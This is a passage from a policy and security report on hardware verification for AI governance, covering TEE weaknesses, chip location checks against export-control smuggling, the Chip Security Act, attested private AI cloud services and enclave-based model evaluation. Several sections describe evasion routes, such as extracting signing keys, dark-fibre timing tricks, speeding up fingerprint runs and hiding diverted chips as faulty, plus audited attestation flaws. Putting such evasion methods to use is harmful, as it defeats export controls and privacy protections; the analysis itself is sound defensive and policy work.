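Unlike a software flaw, a hardware flaw may require replacing the chip. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that TEEs often have cryptographic methods built into the hardware. If one of those methods is broken, users need new hardware. This is already the case for the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

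AMD's attestation reports and the licence checks in Petrie's proposed off-switches both use elliptic-curve signatures, which someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. A cloud company could retire the affected servers over a few years. Treaty members would face a harder problem, because they would have to decide whether to keep relying on forgeable evidence or shut down chips that people were using legitimately.

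Designers could let firmware replace the cryptography, but then anyone who controlled the updates could install a weaker method or a back door. Petrie's blocks avoid this because their public key is permanently wired in, but that also makes them impossible to repair. Chips could carry two unrelated signature methods and require both, so an attacker would have to break both. This would take more circuitry and make signing licences more work, but it seems worthwhile for hardware that has to enforce an agreement for a decade.

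### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

Ansari's case for accepting breakable hardware, described earlier, depends on what different attackers can do. Companies trying to avoid licences or reports would mostly attack software, and well-funded groups outside government might physically attack selected chips. The hardware is good enough against both if it makes cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

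TEE.fail weakens this argument for the TEEs now on sale. The attack device costs less than $1,000, so any company that can afford an AI server can afford one. Even buying one for each of the 1,250 servers in the 10,000-GPU cluster described earlier would cost no more than $1.25 million, plus labour. Inspectors can't count on finding traces, because a stolen key still works after the device is removed. The evidence would have to come from seals, cameras or sealed enclosures like those in the FlexHEG design, which ordinary servers don't come with.

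If servers did have reliable seals, random inspections could work well against large-scale cheating. If an owner tampered with 100 of the 1,250 servers to hide a training run, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one broken seal. This assumes that every registered processor must sign its own reports, so the owner can't use one stolen key for the whole cluster. If the owner tampered with only one server, to copy a model or a patient database, the chance would fall to 4%. Tamper-evidence therefore protects a limit on large training runs much better than it protects a secret.

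Inspections can also come too late. The training run of $10^{25}$ operations described earlier would take 10,000 H100s about a month, so inspectors who visited every three months might find the broken seals long after it had finished. They could report the violation, but the developer could already have copied the model elsewhere. Ansari acknowledges that this weakens the comparison with nuclear inspection, because uranium can't be copied like a file. Chips are also harder than uranium to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive.

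The opposing view is that enforcement hardware has to withstand attacks by a state without help from inspectors. An off-switch in a smuggled chip can't depend on inspectors, because they don't know where the chip is. A government that leaves a treaty can expel the inspectors and keep the hardware. In these cases, evidence of tampering either reaches no one or arrives when the owner no longer cares. RAND's study of such mechanisms, which Ansari cites, concludes that more research is needed on how to keep them secure in an adversary's possession.

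Ansari's standard is better for an agreement whose members admit inspectors and would face serious consequences if caught. It gives negotiators an option that could be built sooner than a chip no state can break, and it allows for some attacks succeeding. It isn't enough for export controls or remote off-switches, though these might not need perfect resistance either. If breaking a lock took a laboratory a week per chip, ten laboratories would need 19 years to unlock 10,000 chips. But the lock would have to avoid the shared flaws described earlier, and nobody has yet built such a lock and let a state-level laboratory try to break it.

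## Location checks on exported AI chips

Inspectors must find a server before they can examine its seal, and servers subject to export controls are hard to find. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but most chips pass through several companies after leaving the factory, and officials rarely know where they end up. Location verification is meant to provide evidence of where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known locations. Nvidia already has a tool for this that covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. Location verification appears to be the largest attempt now in use to check compliance with a cross-border rule by technical means.

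Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, so the total is at least what those schemes moved. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group, have modelled the total. But Jacob Feldgoise, who studied location checks with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that the undetected share could be 50% or 90%. For the same number of detected chips, the total would be five times as large at 90% as at 50%.

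A chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it could be diverted at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

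### Distance from a stopwatch

A server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the trip took $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ is at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

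The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, because cables follow coasts and roads, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip 300 km away could in principle answer in 3 milliseconds but might take 10, which would show only that it was within 1,000 km of the server. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply can reduce this error. If several servers run the test, each one's maximum distance gives a circle around it, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

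An owner who slows a chip's replies only makes the chip look further away, which doesn't help if the owner has to prove that it is near.

A location check for export controls only has to show that the chip is not in China, which is often easy without finding its exact position. The island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a genuine reply to a Singapore server within 19 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The check is harder in Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip would have to reply to a server in Hanoi within about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that.

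The verifier can shrink the circle by assuming a more typical internet speed, such as 100 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 500 km. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an owner could use dark fibre, a private cable with no other traffic. Signals on such a cable travel at nearly 200 km per millisecond, so a chip almost 1,000 km away could pass as one within 500 km. Radio links are faster still, at about 300 km per millisecond. A limit that holds for any cable or radio link is therefore 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply. Even at radio speed, a reply to Singapore within 12 milliseconds rules out Hainan.

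Timing shows only that something near the server answered. If replies didn't have to be signed, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. If only the GPU holds the signing key, the computer has to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which adds a delay the server can detect. But a smuggler who has copied the key can have the computer sign the numbers itself and pass the test. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys of this kind from server processors. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that someone with laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam could extract them from a GPU.

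### Why timing beat inspections

Timing is much less precise than the alternatives. IAPS compared three ways of locating a chip remotely:

| Method | Source of the location | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The chip works out its own position | About 3–100 m | Equipment to fake the signal costs as little as $200; signals may not reach indoors |
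| Network surroundings | Nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses | About 50–500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
| Timing | Round trips to servers at known places | About 10–1,000 km | Needs well-placed, secure servers |

Owners can falsify the signals or data that the precise methods use, and smugglers have a strong motive to do so, but no owner can change the limit that the timing method depends on.

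Feldgoise and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which covers all three methods in the table. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

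Inspections and timing, the two methods that passed, were compared in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, which estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

IAPS estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each, and the system could check every chip daily. If an inspection trip cost $5,000, $1 million would pay for 200 visits. An inspector might see thousands of chips on one visit, but the owner could move them the next day.

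The simulation is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a single assumption about prices or smuggling rates. But its scenarios are simulated, and the number of diverted chips that timing would catch in practice depends on how many smugglers manage to fake their replies, which nobody has measured. Feldgoise also says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. He expects location checks mainly to generate leads, and wants inspectors to follow them up.

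The CSET study estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times. That distance adds only a third of a millisecond to a round trip. At that accuracy, the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, so it would miss a chip that a provider in Johor had passed to another company across town. Tech Times also reported that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

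### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel tested a way to recognise a GPU without a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. The many processing units on a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and small physical differences affect the order in which they succeed. The record of which unit got which number serves as a fingerprint.

The server sends a fresh random number, called a seed, that determines which parts of the chip participate and how long each waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner can't store an old fingerprint and reuse it. The manufacturer or regulator has to measure each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chip is sold.

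The test ran each of 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Tee and Happel used eight of every ten runs as the register and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they made no mistakes, though the margin of error allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

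These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. If the 1.2% error rate held for 100,000 GPUs, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200. Picking out the right chip also gets harder as the register grows. Tee and Happel have not established whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts or changes in temperature. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, registering each chip would take about 100 minutes.

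Speed may be a more serious obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract to work out the signal's travel time. An owner who made the calculation 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km further away without changing the total response time. Tee and Happel recognise the danger of faster runs and say that the method's security would need to be tested through repeated attempts to break it. For now, a fingerprint looks more useful as an extra identity check alongside a quick signed reply.

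### What Fleet Intelligence can establish

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes this as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company introduced it in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Earlier in November, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

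The tool's best evidence is about a GPU's identity. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the GPUs' health and verifies their integrity cryptographically. But Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News. If so, the tool would have to rely on weaker evidence for older chips such as the H100.

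EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool infers location from communication delays and data from the servers. The delays are hard to shorten, but the server data comes from machines that the customer controls.

Nvidia's announcement describes no way for Fleet Intelligence to stop or slow a chip that fails a check. In the terms used at the start, the tool is closest to a contract with an audit, except that the auditor gets some signed evidence. It would become an admission check only if the chip needed a key or licence that depended on the result, as with the off-switches described earlier. IAPS mentions that possibility and calls it "region locking". Region locking already stops some printer cartridges from working outside the region where they were sold.

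People therefore have to act on a failed check, and Nvidia has not said what would happen to a provider that refuses to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that the company also gave no start date or list of chips. Nvidia did not give the total number of its GPUs in use either, so the share that 100,000 represents is unknown. That figure is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years.

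A smuggler who buys through a shell company has no reason to install the tool. The requirement is more likely to catch a provider that buys chips openly and then sends some of them on, because those chips would stop responding or respond too slowly. But chips also stop responding when they break, when engineers move them or when a network fails. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were offline on a given day for innocent reasons, a provider could report a few dozen diverted chips as faulty and hide them among the 1,000 offline ones. Inspectors could make good use of the visits that Feldgoise recommends as a supplement by asking to see the hardware reported as faulty.

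### The customer at the other end

Even perfect knowledge of a chip's location would not show who is using it, because GPUs can be used remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would return the same signed reply in the same time in both cases. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, consider remote access through the cloud the easiest way around controls on physical chips.

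Remote attestation doesn't close this gap either, because it doesn't show who is paying for the work or who will receive the finished model. A provider could demand a signed certificate from each customer, but a shell company can get a certificate too. Someone has to find out who owns the shell company, which takes company records, bank records and sometimes an investigator.

The Commerce Department addressed this route with a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Martin, the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Officials can therefore question a data centre's plans before it receives the chips, when they have the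 most leverage. Once the chips are running, the restriction depends mostly on how carefully the provider checks its customers.

Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation that would give the rule explicit backing from Congress. Honest buyers will bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face new compliance requirements. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

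### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a condition set by a supplier. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that endorses the bill. A House committee approved a revised text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

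The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it was close. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contained three chip measures, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Both chambers still had to pass the bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, names the Chip Security Act as one of the three measures.

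The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and using techniques that already exist. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. Commerce would choose among these options, so the Act wouldn't necessarily require timing checks.

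Commerce would also have to make a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This would cover chips that stop responding, so a smuggler couldn't safely avoid detection by blocking a chip's responses. The text filed with the House Rules Committee as a proposed amendment to the defence bill would also require reports of attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent the mechanism.

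Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating equipment out. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the law were enacted in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Her criticism of the audits is hard to answer and gives Commerce a good reason to make them unannounced.

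Opponents worry more about what the mechanism could become. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American hospitals, companies and military bases use the same chips, so a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate or even disable those chips. The original Senate bill also required two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center argues would in effect lead to a kill switch.

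The main duties in the committee's version are to verify and report, and the duty to study an off-switch does not require building one. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers the charge by citing a clause on kill switches and geofencing (making a chip work only in approved places). The final wording of that clause matters because Commerce may later require stronger mechanisms. The group also says that companies, not agencies, would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

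A location check poses a much smaller security risk than a remote off-switch. A chip that only signs a random number reveals little beyond its identity and rough distance, and it could be built to answer only servers it recognises. Like any firmware, the code that does this could still contain a flaw. A remote off-switch carries the risk that Nvidia's security chief described, and it would also strengthen foreign objections to American control. Beijing was already raising such objections in 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over location tracking and other alleged risks in its H20 chips.

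Chip makers have given conflicting answers on feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia can hardly argue that basic checks are impossible when it says its tool already verifies the location of 100,000 GPUs, but it is still fair to call the checks "untested" against determined smugglers.

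Supporters don't claim that the checks would be perfect. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, partly because of the data it would provide. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that BIS currently has no reliable way to know where chips go after export. Even placing a chip within a loose circle around Singapore would be an improvement, and a small agency could use a list of missing chips to decide where to send its inspectors. Such a list requires a record of where every chip should be. The committee's version allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't require it to. Without that record, officials couldn't notice that a chip was missing if it had never reported.

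## Services already running on attested hardware

The largest services that run on attested hardware protect users' privacy rather than enforce export controls. Apple, Google and Meta use such hardware to run AI models on data that they promise not to read, such as private messages and emails. A phone can run a small model, but a larger one needs a data centre, where the server has to decrypt a message before the model can summarise it. The three companies therefore designed their services so that the phone checks the server before sending it anything.

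Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that summarising a text or an email uses the service, while proofreading and rewriting stay on the device. The device makes this choice without telling the user. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to summarise recordings and improve suggestions on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Meta's Private Processing offers summaries and writing help in WhatsApp. Since May 2026 it has also run Incognito Chat, a text-only chat with Meta's AI that Meta cannot read or save, according to *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026).

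### How a phone decides whether to send a message

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes each check. The process starts before any phone connects. When Meta releases new server software, it saves a copy for researchers and sends the software's hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds the hash and the date to a public log and returns a signature, which Meta stores with the software.

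When a user asks for a summary, the following happens:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is running the genuine WhatsApp app but not who is using it. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
2. Meta's systems pick a server without knowing who is asking, and the phone sends that server a fresh random number.
3. The server replies with an attestation report tied to this connection, as in the hospitals' example. Here the report also covers Cloudflare's signatures.
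4. The phone checks the report much as the hospitals' verifier did, using a copy of AMD's root key in the app.
5. The phone confirms that Cloudflare signed each measurement, that the software belongs to the right service and has not expired, and that it is not on a list of withdrawn software.
6. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the message so that only that server can read it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

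Meta publishes the list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. A server cut off from updates could therefore keep using withdrawn software for at most a day.

The phone relies on Cloudflare's signature, so it doesn't need to read the log. Many public logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets outsiders detect removed or rewritten entries. Meta says Cloudflare keeps a simple log instead, so users have to trust Cloudflare to publish everything it signs.

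Even a correctly run log only shows which software Meta released. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking that the operator runs a log correctly from checking that its entries are safe to rely on. The second check requires someone to examine the software, which they may get late. Apple promises to publish its server software within 90 days of logging it, and Meta may hold back a release for about as long if it contains security fixes that are still secret. A malicious version could handle private messages for weeks before outsiders saw it. The log would still contain its hash, so the company could not later deny having released it. Meta also keeps its models and their standing instructions private, so outsiders can confirm only that the log contains the hashes of these files.

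Users also have to trust WhatsApp, which Meta writes and which contains the root key, the minimum firmware versions and Cloudflare's public key. Meta could remove the checks in an update, though researchers who reverse-engineered the app might notice.

### Who the user still has to trust

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an Apple phone similarly encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software matches an entry in a public log that Apple itself publishes.

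In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone checks only whether the server can use a particular Google key, according to NCC Group's review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). A central Google system called Borg Prime examines the server's attestation and decides whether the server may use that key. Google publishes hashes of its software before using it, but Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists outside inspection of the attestation evidence as a plan for future releases.

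| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the machines | Apple, and Google Cloud since 2026 | Google | Meta |
| Approves the software | Apple | Google | Meta |
| Keeps the public record | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What the phone checks | The server's software, against the log | That the server can use a Google key | The server's software and Cloudflare's signature |
| What outsiders can examine | All server software, and some source code | Hashes, and audits that Google arranges | Server software, but not models or their instructions |

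Anderson and colleagues, who spent 100 person-days on their review, conclude that Google's design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that data could still leak if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips, and homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are far too slow to replace them. This argument is good for the hardware but weaker for the software, because a phone that accepts only publicly logged software forces the company to leave a record of any change, even one its whole leadership supports.

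### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviews are better evidence than the companies' own descriptions because they include failures. The security firm Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into examining Meta's service before launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group found another 21 in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

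Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the serious flaws. The server read some of its settings after the chip had measured the software, so a malicious employee could have used a setting to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. The attestation reports also contained no random number from the phone, so someone who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys, then impersonated the service indefinitely from anywhere.

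Another weakness was that phones accepted attestations from AMD machines that did not belong to Meta. Meta now records its authorised processors in the outside log. This remedy is in production and resembles the ownership certificates described earlier.

Two of Trail of Bits' findings were that log entries never expired and that the system didn't enforce the separation between entries for different services. Meta's current white paper describes rules for expiry and separation.

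Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and chose not to fix eight that were minor or informational. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the basic idea of a TEE, and expects other services to contain similar flaws. Meta could afford two audits and wrote its own start-up software to fix one of the issues. A group of hospitals would probably have to buy a finished product and trust that the vendor had been as careful.

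Dittmar and colleagues examined Apple's service without Apple's help. They confirmed that Apple devices follow the published protocol, but found that the servers handle access tokens less strictly than Apple's documents describe. Each request needs a "one-time" token, but they could use the same token between two and five times. The server also accepted a second, longer-lasting token after they blanked out its signature. Apple's published source code includes a check for that signature, but the check did not seem to be switched on.

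These flaws did not expose anyone's messages, but they show that a service can differ from its documentation for months without users knowing. Apple publishes only part of the code and its builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't check for such differences by rebuilding the software from source. They have to analyse the compiled programs, which takes much more skill. Trail of Bits found that Meta's server images were not fully reproducible either.

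Because some attacks need physical access, like the two from 2025, it matters who guards the buildings. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the server, and checks it again on arrival with an outside observer present. It also routes requests without knowing whose they are, so an intruder who controls one server can't target a particular user. Apple's *SOC 3* report (2026) adds that a server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and that one signing session may cover thousands of servers. An independent auditor judged these controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but the audit did not cover physical security at three companies that house some of the machines, or the integrity of Apple's AI.

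### When another company owns the machines

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Of the three services, this comes closest to joint operation by rivals, since Google sells phones that compete with Apple's. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is.

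Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. For parts that could leak data, it requires evidence from the chips of at least two independent companies. An attacker who extracted an Intel key with a device like the one used in TEE.fail would also have to defeat a second company's hardware. This is a sensible answer to the physical attacks, but Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the announcement is evidence of a plan and a partial launch. In a post for Google Cloud, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say the platform they built with Apple meets Apple's goals for security and transparency.

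Google runs the machines, but Apple alone writes the rules and approves the software. In the other services, one company does all three. These services are good evidence that ordinary phones can check attestations routinely, and that a large operator can keep attested servers running through frequent updates. They provide little evidence about cases where several organisations have to agree on the rules.

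Meta can update its servers without anyone else's approval. Each week it releases a new version of its basic server image with the latest security fixes. It starts new machines with that version, moves traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. If ten hospitals had to approve each release, they would need to give 520 approvals a year, and one slow hospital could leave all ten running software with a known security hole.

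The privacy of these services also makes oversight harder. If Incognito Chat gives someone dangerous medical advice, Meta has no copy of the conversation to review or hand to a regulator. Researchers can examine the server software and test the model with their own questions, but they can't find out how often real users receive bad answers unless users report them.

### Testing a model without seeing it

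Outside evaluators and AI developers have a problem closer to that of the two hospitals. An evaluator who sends secret test questions to a developer risks letting the developer train on them, while a developer who gives the evaluator a copy of the model risks theft. Each side could instead put its secret in a TEE that the other can't read.

The non-profit OpenMined tried evaluating AI in a secure enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side uploaded its asset and a fake version of it. A researcher wrote the test program using only the fakes, and both sides then reviewed the program, along with rules about its inputs and outputs, and signed it. Once the hardware had passed attestation, the assets went over encrypted connections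 to an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher received the results, and the machine shut down and erased the rest.

Neither side risked anything valuable, because the public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and the institute's test data was five rows from a public dataset. The most useful finding was that the machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4%, of the 28 minutes and 3 seconds it took to write, approve and run the test. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. With a secret model, a long test and lawyers involved, the human part would probably take days. Participants also found the security details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

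OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later pilot that used real secrets, with two tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI, ran unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

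This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 test, because several organisations with conflicting interests trusted the system with assets they wanted to protect. But the machines were in Google's cloud, and Google had a motive to see the questions and also controlled the building. The chips' makers exclude this situation from their guarantees. The evaluators accepted this arrangement, which was reasonable enough for a pilot. A regulator testing a model that its developer wants to keep on the market might insist on a neutral data centre. It would also need evidence that the model in the TEE was the one customers use, such as a hash that matches the deployed model's.

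Other projects are at earlier stages. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked with the confidential computing company Tinfoil (2026) on a design that would give auditors limited access to a model's internal calculations. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations that protect both models and test data, and to draw on the results when developing voluntary standards.

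### Federations outside AI testing

Secure multi-party computation has a longer record of use among parties who want to keep their data secret from each other, at least for simple calculations. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade the right to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. The farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because the bids would reveal how cheaply each farm could produce. Danisco, the growers' association and a research group each ran a computer that held shares of every bid. The three computers calculated the market price, and none of the operators could read the bids alone.

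Unlike with the phone services, the buyer and the sellers both helped to run the auction, and neither side could see the bids on its own. The auction also had one fixed rule and one short calculation, so the three operators never had to approve weekly updates or decide what counts as research.

Catena-X, the car industry's data space, has the opposite strengths. It covers many companies and many kinds of data, but it relies on contracts for most rules about how the data is later used.

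| Case | Organisations | What cryptography enforces | What rests on contract or trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Apple and Google, with Intel and Nvidia hardware | Devices accept only software that Apple approved | Google's physical security; Apple's choice of rules | Announced June 2026, with protections phased in |
| Enclave test of GPT-2 | Three | Both sides approve the program; neither sees the other's asset | Careful review of the program | One test with stand-ins, 2024 |
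| Evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Five | Weights and questions stay hidden | Google's physical security; use of the right model | Pilot with real secrets |
| Danish beet auction | Three operators, about 1,200 farmers | Bids stay secret unless operators collude | The operators' independence; honouring the trades | Used for real trades in 2008 |
| Catena-X | Companies across the car industry | Checks on a partner's identity | Most limits on later use | In operation |

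### Launches and missing failures

A deployment proves that something is possible for particular organisations at a particular time, but it doesn't show how often similar attempts succeed, because companies usually announce launches and seldom disclose abandoned projects. If ten groups tried to agree on a shared policy and nine gave up, the public record might contain only the one that succeeded.

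OpenMined's history suggests that the gap could be large. It has worked on its software for nearly a decade and lists pilots and partnerships with organisations including Twitter, Microsoft, Meta, Reddit and the US Census Bureau. Yet it describes the Gemini tests as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model at this level. Some of the earlier projects had different aims, so not all of them were failed attempts at this. But the obstacles OpenMined lists from those years are mostly organisational rather than cryptographic, such as firewalls that nobody wants to open, partners that update their software at different times, and conflicting demands about whom to trust. Grants and donations fund much of this work, so OpenMined's survival is weak evidence that developers or regulators would buy the service.

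Even successful services usually publish few of the numbers that another group would need. Google, for example, says its infrastructure can answer millions of queries a second, but that figure describes capacity, not use of the private service. The 28 minutes that Trask and colleagues recorded are more helpful to a hospital planning a federation because they show where the time went. Future pilots could also report how many partners withdrew, how long the lawyers took, how often machines with nothing wrong with them failed attestation, and how quickly everyone approved an urgent fix.

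## The legal and political record on who controls the keys

Apple alone decides which software on Google's machines its phones will trust. Every form of policy-bound compute gives this kind of power to whoever approves the software and whoever runs the root certificates that identify genuine chips. If chips ever need operating licences, whoever issues them will have it too. A government that can give orders to any of these parties can affect machines in countries where it has no authority.

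### A Finnish hospital and its American chips

Suppose the Finnish hospital runs the laboratory's model on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs rented from an American cloud company with a data centre in Finland.

| Role | Who holds it | States with the most leverage | What the holder could do under orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificates and firmware signing | AMD and Nvidia | United States | Stop certifying a machine, or certify a fake one |
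| Manufacturing | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan | Stop deliveries, or alter a chip |
| Running the machines | The cloud company | United States, Finland | Switch them off, or open them |
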